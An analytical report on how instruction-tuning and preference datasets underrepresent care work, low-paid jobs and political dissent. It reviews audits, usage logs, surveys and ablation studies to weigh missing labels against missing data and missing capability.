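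In *Value Imprint*, Obi, Pant and colleagues (2024) audited data that developers had released for training. They examined which human values the examples expressed, rather than sorting requests by task. They drew up a list of seven values from a search of philosophy and ethics journals, and five researchers used it to label 6,501 examples from hh-rlhf, Anthropic's public collection of preferred and rejected answers.

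Before starting, all five labelled the same 200 examples. Their agreement was 0.85 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. That is high for such abstract categories. Information seeking was the most common category, with 37% of the examples, followed by wisdom and knowledge with 31%. Justice and human or animal rights was the least common, with 3.1%.

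The team then trained a small language model on these labels and ran it on the whole of hh-rlhf and on two other datasets. One was WebGPT Comparisons, OpenAI's collection of answers to questions, and the other was Alpaca GPT-4, a set of instructions with answers written by GPT-4. These are three of the seven values:

| Value | hh-rlhf, preferred | hh-rlhf, rejected | WebGPT | Alpaca GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
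| Wisdom and knowledge | 33.84% | 33.71% | 78.17% | 66.56% |
| Information seeking | 31.71% | 31.82% | 5.67% | 26.45% |
| Justice and rights | 1.76% | 1.76% | 0.04% | 0.17% |

Justice and rights made up between 0.04% and 1.76% of each dataset, and Obi and colleagues concluded that all three underrepresent this category. The ranking of the values is fairly convincing, but the small percentages need more caution. The lowest figure, 0.04%, is about eight examples out of 19,578, and when people checked 500 of the model's labels, they found 84% correct. In hh-rlhf, the share of justice examples that people found in their sample was nearly twice the share the model found in the whole dataset, so either the sample was unusual or the model missed many examples.

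The model was much worse at recognising empathy and well-being than justice. On a score where 1 is perfect, it got 0.63 for empathy, 0.65 for well-being and 0.88 for justice. Empathy and well-being are the categories closest to care, so this audit is least reliable for studying care work.

The two hh-rlhf columns are almost identical. If the people comparing answers had favoured those that showed more concern for justice, the preferred column should have a higher figure. Instead, the labels seem to follow the request, which is the same for both answers. The model also read at most 128 tokens of each conversation, and the two versions usually differ only in the assistant's last reply, so in longer conversations it may never have reached the part that was different. The audit therefore mostly measures what people asked about, and much less which answers the training rewarded.

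An auditor could measure what was rewarded by labeling each reply without seeing its request, then looking only at pairs where one reply expresses a value and the other doesn't. If the reply with the value was preferred in 70% of those pairs, training on them would probably encourage that value, even if it was rare in the dataset.

The justice category includes requests from people proposing to violate someone's rights as well as from people trying to defend their own. In one example, a user asks for advice on buying a slave, and the assistant replies, "Are you sure you want to do that?" A dataset could therefore score well on justice without containing any requests from tenants who want help organising a rent strike.

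The team also had no reference distribution. They call justice underrepresented without comparing its share with any outside measure of how often people need help with it. They may well be right, but the percentages alone aren't enough to show it.

Because they read the examples by hand, the annotators also found preferred answers that nobody should want a model to learn from, which a table of category shares would not have revealed. One user had asked how to make society less beneficial to women, and the preferred answer suggested changing the definition of "woman".

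### How each reference misleads

Chat logs record requests from people who use the product and keep using it. In its March report, Anthropic found that people who had joined at least six months earlier were about five percentage points more likely to have a successful conversation, as judged by Claude. They may have learned to use it better, but Anthropic noted that it couldn't observe people who had signed up a year earlier and then stopped. A carer who got a useless appeal letter and gave up wouldn't appear in the logs.

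Researchers sometimes exclude such people on purpose. The figures on how use deepens over time in OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) leave out anyone who sent no messages in the 28 days after creating an account, along with banned users and those under 18. That is reasonable for studying active users, but an auditor who relied on these figures would miss everyone who signed up and never started using ChatGPT.

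Logs also reflect what the product can already do. Multimedia requests, such as making an image, rose to 7.8% of ChatGPT messages after OpenAI released a new image model in April 2026, according to OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026).

The dates of a sample affect which needs appear in it. Coursework fell from 19% of Claude.ai conversations in November 2025 to 12% in February 2026, and Anthropic thought winter holidays were part of the reason. In its June report, Anthropic found that personal use rose from about 35% of conversations on weekdays to nearly 50% at weekends. Just before the US filing deadline in April, tax questions were eight times as common as on an average day in May. A reference built from one working week would understate personal needs and miss most needs that come with a deadline.

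Employment figures avoid these problems because they count a home health aide whether or not she has ever used a chatbot. But O*NET leaves out unpaid work like the carer's. Matching requests to occupations also gives a poor idea of who sent them. When Anthropic surveyed about 9,700 Claude users in the spring of 2026, 23% were managers, but management tasks made up only 4% of sessions. Anthropic attributes the gap to managers using Claude for other things.

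Some auditors weight each job by its wages as well as its number of workers, as OpenAI did for GDPval. Wang and colleagues report results both ways. Wage weighting can hide a gap for poorly paid workers. For example, a hypothetical occupation might have 2% of workers and pay half the average wage, so it accounts for 1% of total wages. If 1% of a dataset's examples cover that occupation, the ratio is 0.5 against employment and 1 against wages, so the gap appears only in the comparison with employment. Wage weighting is still reasonable for estimating effects on the economy.

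Wages can also influence an audit less obviously. Anthropic estimates the value of a task by the hourly wage of Americans who do it for a living. By that measure, the average value of work on Claude.ai fell from $49.30 to $47.90 between November and February, partly because people asked more simple questions about things like sport and home maintenance, though the answers hadn't become less useful to them. An auditor who counted tokens instead of conversations would also give well-paid work extra weight, because in work conversations, tasks from the best-paid third of occupations used about twice as many tokens as tasks from the worst-paid third.

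The best second reference has the opposite fault to chat logs. Time-use surveys, for instance, count unpaid care and include people who have never used a chatbot, but they measure hours, and an hour spent washing someone may produce no questions. If care work has a low ratio against both chat logs and a time-use survey, the gap is much more believable than if it shows up against only one.

### Missing labels, missing data and missing priority

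If an auditor finds no category for carers' appeals in a developer's scheme, the absence could mean three things, which are easy to confuse.

The dataset might contain 2,000 such letters filed under "generation", in which case only the label is missing. This may do no harm, because a model learns from the letters, not the category's name. But if a new filter removed most of them, the developer's tables would hardly change, and probably nobody would notice. To detect a missing label, the auditor has to search the examples, including those in the residual category.

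If the search finds almost nothing, the data is missing. The academic calendar is the clearest case here, since students asked about it and the generated set had no questions on it. A sample can miss rare requests, though, as TUNA's could. If a random sample of n examples contains none of some kind, that kind could still make up as much as about 3/n of the dataset, at 95% confidence. An auditor who labels 10,000 random examples from a dataset of a million and finds no strike leaflets can conclude only that the dataset probably contains fewer than 300.

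A need can also have a label and plenty of data but no priority. A developer might have 2,000 letters filed under "benefits appeals", but no benchmark that tests the task and no reward that depends on whether the model's letters persuade anyone, and nobody would hold back a release because those letters had got worse. Coverage and representation ratios would both look adequate. To find this kind of gap, an auditor has to look at the list of tests, the reward rules and the filter thresholds, or ask the developer which results would make it change its plans.

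## What is known about care work, low-status tasks and dissent

The category lists for InstructGPT, Dolly, No Robots, Tülu 3 and Olmo 3 have no entry for looking after someone, any kind of badly paid work, complaint, protest or union organising. This is weak evidence of neglect, because the lists don't name banking or dentistry either. GLAN, the scheme that GPT-4 wrote, does name subjects, but it doesn't include childcare, elder care or protest.

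Finding out whether anything besides the label is missing takes more work, and the evidence is much better for care than for low-status tasks.

### Care work beside paid work

For the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *American Time Use Survey* (2026), interviewers asked about 6,100 people aged 15 and over what they had done the day before. Averaged over everyone and every day of the week, Americans spent 3.0 hours a day working at a job in 2025 and about 2 hours on housework, cooking, repairs and other household activities. Many also looked after someone they lived with. The bureau's *Daily work and leisure habits of men and women* (2026) puts this at 25% of women, for an average of 2.5 hours, and 19% of men, for 1.9 hours. Spread over the whole population, that is roughly another half an hour a day. The unpaid share of all this work is then

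(2 + 0.5) / (2 + 0.5 + 3.0) ≈ 45%

A scheme built on paid occupations, such as O*NET, does not cover that 45%. Some of it is mowing lawns and fixing cars, which few people would call care, but the total also leaves out care for people who live elsewhere. The bureau's earlier release, *Unpaid Eldercare in the United States* (2023), counted 37.1 million people who gave unpaid care to an older person, or 14% of the population aged 15 and over.

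In 2018 the International Labour Organization (ILO), a UN agency, used data from 64 countries to estimate that people spend 16.4 billion hours a day on unpaid care. UN News reported that this equals two billion people working eight hours a day, and that women do more than three quarters of it. *The hidden workforce*, from the University of Padua Human Rights Centre, describes a later ILO estimate that unpaid care keeps 708 million women out of paid work.

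The time people spend on a task doesn't directly determine how often they ask an assistant about it, so this doesn't show that an assistant needs 45% of its training data to be about the home. But unpaid care involves a lot of writing and form-filling. The American survey counts "filling out paperwork" as household management, so its coders would probably put the carer's appeal letter in that category.

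Separating work from personal use hides this kind of labour too. *How People Use ChatGPT in Australia* (2026) warns that the split can obscure how much people use chatbots for everyday tasks. Anthropic's scheme counts a letter as work if a social worker writes it for a client, but as personal if a daughter writes the same letter. Anthropic's study of how much computing different tasks use covered only conversations about work, so it would have left out the daughter's letter.

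Chat logs may also contain too few carers. Women made up only 12% of the roughly 9,700 people whose survey answers Anthropic linked to their use of Claude. People chose whether to answer and Anthropic dropped infrequent users, so the sample may not represent all of Claude's users, and other assistants may have a more even mix. Still, a developer who took its reference distribution from a group like this would learn about care mostly from men.

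### What carers ask for

*Assessing the Quality of ChatGPT Responses to Dementia Caregivers' Questions* used 60 Reddit posts by dementia carers about memory loss, aggression and driving. Posts about memory loss averaged 218 words, and those about driving averaged 272. The posts are long and specific, so filters for difficulty would probably keep many of them.

*Mapping Caregiver Needs to AI Chatbot Design* (2025) describes how people caring for relatives with dementia talked to a chatbot called Carey. They often started a conversation at a low point, and wanted reassurance as well as practical advice tailored to their situation. One wrote, "I am not getting enough help from the Veterans organization," and another wrote, "I'm afraid that my wife is going to die." Most schemes for categorising tasks would separate those two messages, although one person could easily send both in an evening.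 The research team chose posts in which carers wanted information, which left out anyone who mainly wanted comfort.

Usage studies split care across categories in the same way. In 2026 Anthropic sorted 37,657 conversations in which people asked Claude for guidance into nine domains. Parenting has its own domain, but more than 75% of the conversations fell into four others: health and wellness, careers, relationships, and finance. Anthropic counted each conversation once, under its most prominent topic. If a woman asks about her father's falls, what a care home costs and how to talk to a brother who won't help, the conversation could count as health, finance or relationships. Finding out how many of the conversations involved care would require going back to the conversations themselves.

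Some of the questions that matter most are rare even among carers. Han, Aryoyudanta and Choi (2024), in *Comprehensiveness and Readability of ChatGPT’s Answers to Dementia Family Caregivers’ Questions*, searched 35,482 posts on a forum for people affected by dementia. They found 123 questions about moving someone to hospice or palliative care, about one for every 290 posts. The rate would be far lower in a general chat log.

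The training data may still include care work even though the label is missing. Real chat logs such as WildChat surely contain some carers' requests. Researchers have also built training data specifically for carers. *Empathy by Design* (2025) describes fine-tuning a model for caregiving conversations with direct preference optimization, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers without a separate reward model. That project was specialised, so it doesn't show what the makers of general assistants do.

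People also seem to benefit a lot from using chatbots at home, even without a task category for housework. *The Household Impact of Generative AI* (2026) used home browsing records to infer what people used ChatGPT for, based on the sites they visited around the same time. Most of this use accompanied productive online tasks, and the paper estimates from a model that ChatGPT made people 76% to 176% more efficient at them. That estimate covers online chores and doesn't separate out care. The paper also found a widening gap in who uses ChatGPT at home, so the gains may be going to households that need them less.

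### Which medical tasks get tested

The best evidence that some tasks are not given priority comes from medicine, where reviewers have counted what researchers test. *Testing and Evaluation of Health Care Applications of Large Language Models* (Bedi, Liu and colleagues, 2025) sorted 519 studies published between January 2022 and February 2024 into categories, and a study could belong to more than one.

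| Task | Share of studies |
|---|---|
| Medical knowledge, such as licensing exam questions | 44.5% |
| Making diagnoses | 19.5% |
| Educating patients | 17.7% |
| Writing clinical notes | 0.8% |
| Writing referrals | 0.6% |
| Assigning billing codes | 0.2% |
| Writing prescriptions | 0.2% |

About 230 studies tested medical knowledge, four tested note-taking and one tested billing codes. Only 5% of the studies used data from real patient care. Bedi and colleagues argued that researchers should pay more attention to administrative tasks because these tasks take up so much staff time and contribute to doctors' burnout.

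A smaller review, *A framework for human evaluation of large language models in healthcare*, found a similar pattern. Decision support for clinicians accounted for 28.1% of the evaluated uses, and medical education and exams for 24.8%. Patient education and answering medical questions made up most of the rest, leaving 12.5% for everything else, including administration and mental health.

Neither review measures how much attention nursing gets. Bedi and colleagues sorted the studies by specialty using a list of training programmes for American doctors, to which they added dentistry, genetic disorders and general uses. Nursing isn't a doctors' specialty, so studies about nurses had to be sorted into other categories. Three doctors also helped refine the list of healthcare tasks. The Iowa nurses faced the same kind of problem. The omission could make nursing look more neglected than it is,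 because educating patients and their families is a large part of a nurse's job, and patient education was fairly well represented in both reviews.

Newer work has started to fill the gap in nursing and hospital administration. Ma, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *An Evaluation Framework for Large Language Models in Clinical Nursing*, reviewed the research on nursing and worked with eight experts to draw up a preliminary framework for testing models. Zhou, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of Large Language Models for Oncology Nursing Decision Support*, tested models on cancer nursing with standard exam questions and 33 questions about clinical cases, and noted that there was still little evidence on how models perform in nursing. Their test follows the exam format that already dominated research on doctors' work. The paper *Large language models are poor clinical administrators* used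 real health records to test models on jobs such as counting patients and tracking equipment.

As recently as March 2026, *Empowering Informal Caregivers of Persons With Early-Stage Dementia by Large Language Models*, by Zhou, Zhu and colleagues, described the risks of chatbots for family carers, and ways to improve the chatbots' answers, as underexplored.

These findings are good evidence that academic researchers gave care and administration low priority until at least early 2024. They are weaker evidence about developers, who may run private tests that reviewers can't count. Exam questions are also popular because they come with an answer key, which has little to do with status.

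### Why companionship tops one ranking

The carers who told Carey about their fears wanted emotional support, and published figures on how often people use AI for this seem to contradict each other badly. In 2025 Marc Zao-Sanders, a writer and businessman, published a list of the top 100 uses of generative AI in *Harvard Business Review*, with "therapy and companionship" at number one. OpenAI disputed this later that year with a study of its own users, in which relationships and personal reflection made up only 1.9% of ChatGPT messages.

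The shares turn out to be fairly close:

| Source | What it counts | Category | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zao-Sanders | Uses that people describe online | Therapy and companionship | About 4% |
| Anthropic | Conversations with Claude | "Affective" conversations | 2.9% |
| OpenAI | Messages to ChatGPT | Relationships and personal reflection | 1.9% |

Anthropic's category is broad. It includes advice about other people, coaching, counselling, companionship, and sexual or romantic roleplay.

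Zao-Sanders (2025), in *Making Sense of Research on How People Use AI*, explained that his list had well over 100 uses, so one of them could come first with about 4% of the data. The rest of the explanation is arithmetic. Suppose one category has share a, and somebody splits a larger category with share b into k equal parts. The smaller category outranks every one of those parts when

a > b / k

In OpenAI's data, writing made up 28.1% of messages, while relationships and personal reflection made up 1.9%. If writing were split into 15 equal categories, each would rank below relationships and personal reflection. Zao-Sanders' top 100 has at least 20 uses that are about writing. Tutoring, at 10.2%, would need to be split into only six categories. A few more splits like these would put emotional support at the top of a ranking based on OpenAI's own figures.

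The sources also differ in which uses of AI they capture. Zao-Sanders collected posts from public forums, a method called social listening. People post about experiences that affected them strongly, and many will tell strangers under a false name what they wouldn't put in a survey. Few post about routine help, such as having a chatbot correct their punctuation. Company logs include routine requests and personal crises and count them equally, but each company's logs cover only one product and can't show what happened to the person afterwards.

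The newer edition, Harvard Business Review's *How People Are Really Using AI in 2026* (2026), draws on 12,637 uses and adds LinkedIn, TikTok and YouTube as sources. Therapy and companionship is still first, relationship advice is seventh and drafting emails is 42nd. A developer who allocated training data by that ranking would badly underestimate how much people want help with emails.

Care for relatives is spread across health, relationships, money, cooking and letters, so it may never rank high on any list of uses, even if the total, which nobody has published, is large. Zao-Sanders, by contrast, counted therapy and companionship as one use, which helped it rank first.

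### Low-status tasks

The evidence on low-status tasks is thinner and mostly indirect. Anthropic found that transport, food preparation and serving, and construction were under-represented compared with their share of US employment, both among the people it surveyed in 2026 and in Claude sessions. The lower-paid tasks that appear in Claude's logs include telemarketing and clerical work, which people do at a desk.

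Most of this gap could simply reflect physical work that software can't do. To allow for that, an auditor can weight each occupation's share of employment, s, by the fraction of its work that people do digitally, d:

q_c = s_c d_c / Σ s_k d_k

Suppose, using invented figures, that cleaners are 3% of workers and do 5% of their work digitally, while the average for all workers is 30%. Cleaning's expected share of the examples then falls from 3% to 0.5%, which is still 5,000 in a dataset of a million. If the auditor found only 200, the physical nature of cleaning couldn't explain the shortfall.

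Even this adjusted figure leaves out much of what a cleaner might want help with. O*NET describes the tasks that people carry out for their employers. It doesn't describe what they have to deal with because they hold the job:

| Worker | Physical work | Part of the job that involves text | Problem that comes with the job |
|---|---|---|---|
| Home care aide | Lifting and washing a client | Notes on each visit | Unpaid travel time between clients |
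| Farm worker | Picking and spraying | Reading a pesticide label in a second language | Deductions from pay for housing |
| Delivery driver | Driving and carrying | Messages to customers | An app that has closed his account |
| Live-in nanny | Looking after children | Planning meals and school runs | A contract with no fixed hours |

An assistant could help with everything in the last two columns, but the tasks in the last column don't appear in any job description. A classifier that matches requests to occupations would probably count the driver's appeal as legal work, a well-paid profession, and so undercount use by transport workers. The low figures for these occupations therefore show that few people ask Claude for help with the tasks themselves, but they are much weaker evidence of how many cleaners and drivers use it.

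OpenAI's 2025 study came closer to answering this, because it linked messages to users' occupations. Making decisions and solving problems ranked first or second in every occupational group with enough data. People in very different jobs seem to use ChatGPT in similar ways, which suggests that general training data may serve cleaners about as well as accountants. To protect privacy, though, OpenAI withheld results based on too few users, and domestic and farm workers could easily be among those left out.

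O*NET's 23 job families include farming, food service and cleaning, so an audit that uses O*NET at least has labels for them. The benchmarks that Wang and colleagues studied did not cover ten of the 23 families. Customer service is better represented. In τ-bench, a 2024 benchmark from the company Sierra, a model handles requests from customers of a shop and an airline. The model does the service worker's job, so the benchmark doesn't test whether it can help a worker with a rota or a rude customer.

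*Generative AI and the Reallocation of Time* (2026) reports how much time people saved with AI on 156 work tasks, each chosen by at least 30 respondents. They saved time on 140 of them, with the largest savings in problem-solving and data analysis (11.8%). Ten tasks took longer with AI, mostly ones involving physical coordination or customer complaints. With only ten tasks, the pattern could be partly chance. The researchers suggested that AI gets in the way when a task needs someone's presence or a lot of judgment about the situation. A lack of suitable training data is another possible cause, and the study can't separate the two.

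People dismiss some low-status requests that are unrelated to a job because they're easy. Companies do count several of these. "Cooking and Recipes" is one of the 24 topics in OpenAI's taxonomy, and Anthropic found that people ask for recipes 2.3 times as often at 6 p.m. as on average. Anthropic also reports that its newest users bring lower-wage tasks. Between November 2025 and February 2026, personal use rose from 35% to 42% of conversations on Claude.ai, which Anthropic attributed partly to more casual users signing up. Developers who rely on logs from even a year or two ago will therefore be using data that leans towards programmers.

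It is unknown whether training data on poorly paid work is missing or only lacks a category label. Weighting tasks by wage and filtering them by difficulty are signs that this work has low priority, though both practices also have sensible economic or technical reasons.

### Dissent

The one large and careful source on dissent is *Talking Politics with Artificial Intelligence* (Zu, 2026). Zu used language models to label users' messages from 4.30 million public conversations, and counted a message as political if it concerned public power or the business of governing. This includes messages about elections and wars, as well as requests to explain how a benefit works or to draft a complaint to an agency.

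Political conversations made up 3.3% of WildChat and 3.9% of LMSYS-Chat, a log from a website where people compare models. They made up 18.7% of ShareChat, which consists of conversations that people chose to share publicly. Of 248,935 political messages, 64.7% asked for information, 13.0% for help with writing and 11.8% for work on a document, such as a summary or translation. Another 9.4% expressed an opinion or argued for one. Just over 1% involved mobilisation, party organising, or direct help with public agencies or the law.

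That last figure doesn't measure dissent, because party organising includes applications for party membership and materials for ideological study, which can be closer to the opposite. Zu also told the models to leave out office politics, so a grievance against a manager may not count as political. That is a reasonable choice for a political scientist, but his figures may miss much of the dissent aimed at employers.

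His categories do name protest and collective action, which no instruction dataset described so far does. As Zu points out, neither OpenAI's nor Anthropic's usage reports estimate political use, and none of OpenAI's 24 topics is politics. Ai2 sorted its training data with OpenAI's taxonomy, so the sorting couldn't have shown how much political material Ai2's filters removed.

Some of that material must have survived. If the 302,406 WildChat examples in Olmo 3 Instruct resemble the conversations Zu studied, then roughly

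- 302,406 × 3.3% ≈ 10,000 are political
- 10,000 × 18.7% ≈ 1,900 of those are mainly about government services
- 10,000 × 1% ≈ 100 are mainly for mobilisation, party organising or direct help with agencies.

These estimates are loose, because Ai2 filtered WildChat before using it and the 1% comes from messages in all three logs combined. They suggest that the data isn't missing altogether, but about 100 examples out of 2.15 million is very little, and only some of those would be dissent.

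The gap between 1,900 and 100 also shows how easily a category can hide what people ask for. Both figures describe the same conversations, the first by topic and the second by purpose. The topic of a request for a letter contesting a tax bill is government services, but its purpose could be "writing" or "civic or legal help", and the model can assign only one. Zu's human coders and the model agreed on the purpose only 64% of the time. Many complaints and appeals are probably in the 13.0% filed under writing, along with speeches and politics essays.

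The same could be true of training data. A "rewrite" category might contain a strike leaflet, a nurse's handover notes and a cleaner's message to her agency, in which case only the label is missing. This possibility is the strongest objection to treating a missing label as evidence of neglect. Zu has published his full instructions to the models, so a developer could run them on its own data and add a question about employers.

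Low demand is another possible explanation. People usually organise a protest with other people, and they may want a chatbot's help only with the leaflet. Zu's results fit this, but users' caution could explain them just as well, because WildChat publishes what its users type. Caution could also explain the pattern in Copilot's logs. If an assistant refuses political requests, later logs would also contain fewer of them.

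Differences between places and dates suggest that demand isn't uniformly low. In WildChat, 5.8% of conversations from sub-Saharan Africa were political, compared with 2.3% from North America. The share was 4.0% in countries rated not free and 3.1% in free ones. Zu warns that people who reach such a service in poorer or more restricted countries may already be unusually political. When the Associated Press called the 2024 US presidential election for Donald Trump, the share of Americans' political conversations in which the user took a position rose by 8.5 percentage points.

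Private conversation logs could narrow down the answer, and a few outsiders can now study them indirectly. In February 2026 Anthropic began a pilot in which outside researchers write a fixed set of questions and Claude answers them for each conversation in a sample. A researcher could ask whether the user wanted help opposing an employer, even though Anthropic has no such category. Anthropic picked its first partners, which include METR and a laboratory at the University of Oxford, for their expertise and because it already knew and trusted them. A trade union or a carers' charity would need one of these partners to ask on its behalf.

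## Testing whether missing data becomes missing ability

An audit can show that a kind of request is missing from the data, but not that the assistant is any worse at it. To test that, a developer has to train one model with those examples and one without, then compare their answers. Developers routinely run these comparisons, called ablations, for maths and coding. Removing a category usually makes the model worse at it but rarely eliminates the ability entirely, and adding a category doesn't always help.

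### What a fair test needs

Suppose the category is appeals against refused benefits. The developer trains two copies of the same base model in the same way and on the same number of examples, but replaces the appeals in one copy's data with something else. Both copies then write appeals for people whose cases weren't in the data, and do a comparison task of about the same difficulty, such as summarising a tenancy agreement.

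Let A₁ be the score on appeals after training with the appeals data and A₀ the score without it. Let B₁ and B₀ be the matching scores on the comparison task. Then

loss on appeals = A₁ − A₀

extra loss on appeals = (A₁ − A₀) − (B₁ − B₀)

If only the loss on appeals is above zero, leaving out the data made the model worse at writing in general. If the extra loss is also above zero, carers lost more than other people did, which is how missing data would create a capability gap.

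Using different base models can easily hide the effect of removing training data. Lambert and colleagues trained two base models of similar size, Meta's Llama 3.1 8B and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 7B, on the same Tülu 3 data. The trained models scored 31.5 and 49.4 respectively on MATH, the test of competition problems. That difference is more than twice the effect of removing all the maths data, so we can learn little about instruction data by comparing assistants with different base models.

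The examples also have to be equally good. *NebulaExp-8B* (2026), from a team at the Chinese company ZTE, describes checking the answers in 100,000 training examples and removing the 7.1% that failed. The model's score on the 2025 AIME, a maths competition with 30 questions, rose from 22.1 to 29.2. A developer that compared carefully written appeals with sloppy substitutes would mostly be measuring the difference in quality.

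Matching difficulty is harder for letters than for maths. The ZTE team had the base model try each problem four times and graded the problem by the model's success rate, counting anything below a quarter as hard. A developer could do something similar with letters if people marked the drafts. But if the base model is already bad at appeals because it saw few of them in pretraining, this method would pair appeals with tasks that people find harder, which would hide the existing gap. The method is a good way to give both tasks equal room to improve, but to measure the gap, the developer should match tasks by how hard people find them, perhaps by how long an experienced adviser needs.

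It also helps to test each category both by leaving it out and by training on it alone. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) reports both tests on an Olmo model, using eight categories of preference data. The experiment measured models' awareness of their own internal states, so it doesn't show which data makes an assistant useful. But it does show that leaving out one category at a time can make each one look dispensable when categories overlap. Dropping code barely changed the score (14.2, compared with 14.4 for the full data), although training on code alone produced a score of 8.3.

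### Removing data from Tülu 3

The clearest public ablations of instruction data date from 2024, and the model, Tülu 3's 8-billion-parameter version, is small and old by current standards. Lambert and colleagues removed one group of datasets at a time and retrained it:

| Data removed | Examples removed | GSM8K | MATH | IFEval | AlpacaEval | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 76.2 | 31.5 | 72.8 | 12.4 | 93.1 |
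| Maths | 334,000 | 64.1 | 23.5 | 70.6 | 12.0 | 93.5 |
| Persona data | 285,000 | 76.8 | 30.1 | 53.6 | 13.5 | 93.9 |
| WildChat | 100,000 | 75.8 | 31.8 | 70.1 | 7.5 | 95.2 |
| Safety | 111,000 | 76.9 | 32.6 | 71.0 | 12.4 | 74.7 |

The persona data is the maths, coding and precise instructions that language models wrote to suit short descriptions of people.

Each removal lowered the expected scores most, and the other scores in the table changed by less than three points. This is good evidence that leaving out a category of data can make a model worse at that kind of task. The team apparently didn't replace what it removed, so the model without maths data also trained on about a third less data. The smaller training set probably isn't the main reason for its lower maths scores, because removing the persona data shrank the set by nearly as much and barely changed the GSM8K score.

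In fact, the persona data included about 220,000 of the 334,000 maths problems, so the table also gives a rough idea of how much maths the model needed:

| Maths examples left | GSM8K | MATH |
|---|---|---|
| 334,000 | 76.2 | 31.5 |
| 114,000 | 76.8 | 30.1 |
| 0 | 64.1 | 23.5 |

(The paper's text lists GSM8K among the scores that fell without the persona data, but its figures show a small rise.) Other data also changed between these rows, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the maths data. Still, the last 220,000 problems seem to have added very little, while the model scored 12 points lower on GSM8K with no maths data at all. If other categories behave the same way, having little data is much less of a problem than having none, and a category with a third of the examples an auditor thinks it "should" have may not need more.

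The model without maths in its instruction data kept 84% of its GSM8K score and 75% of its MATH score, so most of that ability must have come from pretraining or the rest of the instruction data.

The team also ran these models on tests it had set aside during development. Removing the maths data lowered the score on DeepMind Mathematics, a set of 56 kinds of maths question, from 32.3 to 23.3, so the model really had become worse at maths. Removing the persona data lowered the IFEval score by 19 points, but that data's precise instructions covered the same 25 types of constraint that IFEval tests. On a new test with 52 other constraints, such as ending every sentence with an emoji, the model scored 17.6 with the persona data and 18.0 without it. The data had taught the model to obey particular constraints but hadn't made it any better at obeying new ones. A developer who wrote 5,000 appeal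 letters to fit its own test could likewise mistake a higher score for a general improvement at writing appeal letters.

WildChat matters most for everyday requests because real people typed its prompts. Removing it cut the AlpacaEval score by about 40%. But AlpacaEval compares a model's answers with those of GPT-4 Turbo, and the answers in this part of WildChat came from GPT-4. Some of the benefit could therefore come from learning to write like GPT-4 rather than from learning what people ask for. The scores also don't show which requests the model handled worse, so carers may have lost more than most users, or nothing.

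### Having the category isn't enough

OpenAI's 2022 comparison of InstructGPT with models tuned on the academic collections T0 and FLAN doesn't isolate the effect of the instruction data, though it is often taken as proof that the mix of tasks matters. Ouyang and colleagues compared each model with a baseline tuned only on OpenAI's own examples. InstructGPT beat the baseline in 73.4% of comparisons, the T0 model in 27%, and the FLAN model in 30%. All of them had the same 175-billion-parameter base model, but InstructGPT had also gone through reinforcement learning, which the T0 and FLAN models had not.

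The model tuned only on OpenAI's examples is a fairer comparison. The academic models did worse than it despite being tuned on around 75 times as many examples, so the extra data evidently didn't make up for being the wrong kind. They did only about as well as an untuned GPT-3 with a carefully written prompt.

It is less clear why the data was the wrong kind. Ouyang and colleagues blamed both the mismatch in task types and a lack of variety in the inputs. The answers also differed. OpenAI's contractors wrote the answers in its examples, and contractors also judged the results. Nobody varied the task categories while keeping everything else the same.

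GLAN, the dataset that grew out of GPT-4's list of 126 disciplines, tests the opposite case, in which almost every academic subject has a place on the list. Li and colleagues trained a small model called Mistral on it and gave it MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects:

| Subjects | Mistral before | After GLAN |
|---|---|---|
| Science and technology | 52.0 | 60.1 |
| Humanities | 56.5 | 54.9 |
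| Social sciences | 73.3 | 71.8 |
| Other, including business and health | 70.1 | 68.6 |

The list included many disciplines in both the humanities and health, yet scores in both groups of subjects fell slightly. Li and colleagues suspected that the style of the answers was the cause. GPT-3.5 had written them, and it tends to work through a problem step by step. This helps with a physics calculation, but it gives the model more chances to go wrong on a question that mostly needs a remembered fact.

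Another possible explanation is the scoring method. The team scored GLAN on the answers it wrote out, whereas researchers had mostly scored earlier models by which option they gave the highest probability. That change could easily move a result by a point and a half. Whichever explanation is right, putting the humanities on the list didn't visibly improve GLAN's humanities results.

The same paper has some of the only figures that bear on care work. The team set aside 50 of GLAN's own questions in each discipline and had GPT-4 score the answers from 1 to 10. These are the average differences between GLAN and Mistral's official instruction-tuned model:

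| Discipline | GLAN's lead |
|---|---|
| Mathematics | +3.81 |
| Physics | +2.67 |
| Paediatrics | +0.55 |
| Nursing | +0.14 |
| Geriatrics | −0.32 |
| Social work | −0.42 |

GLAN should have had an advantage because its training questions came from the same process as the test. It was far ahead in maths but roughly level in care. If the score differences within a discipline had a standard deviation of 2 points, the standard error with 50 questions would be 2/√50, or about 0.28, so the differences in nursing, geriatrics and social work are too small to distinguish from zero. The comparison also can't isolate the effect of the care data, because the two models differed in all of their instruction data. The care data may have been no use, or both models may already have known textbook nursing, which would reassure anyone worried about gaps. Because the test consists of homework questions, the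 results are weak evidence of how well either model would serve a daughter who needs help tonight.

The form of the examples can matter as much as their subject. In *The Imitation Game*, Zhang, Liao and colleagues (2026) rewrote programming contest problems as exam questions in ordinary language, keeping the underlying reasoning. Before this training, a small model scored 76.0 on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks. It scored 77.0 when tuned on the rewritten problems, but 43.9 when tuned on the original contest problems instead.

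Varied wording also helps. *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization* (2025) reports that, in a box-pushing puzzle and a number game, training on varied prompts made models much better at following instructions worded in ways they hadn't seen. A model trained on a single fixed wording can learn to ignore the instruction and play the game as it did in training. These are toy tasks, but they suggest that 500 appeals in carers' own words could be more useful than 5,000 made from one template.

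### Whether one skill carries over to another

Since 2025, several teams have tested whether training on maths and coding teaches a model to reason in general, and their results suggest it does not. If it did, a developer could leave out many everyday categories without much harm.

Hu, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking Barriers*, came closest to the fair test. They trained three copies of one small model with the same reinforcement learning, using 40,000 problems for each. One copy trained on maths, one on code, and one on questions that depend on knowledge, such as those in law, finance and medicine. None of the three improved significantly outside its own area. The copy trained on maths gained 3.1 points on maths tests and lost 1.8 points on everything else.

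There was some transfer that the averages don't show. Training on maths helped with code, which also has strict steps and definite answers. But training on either maths or code made the model worse at legal, medical and financial questions, and a benefits appeal is surely more like those questions than like algebra.

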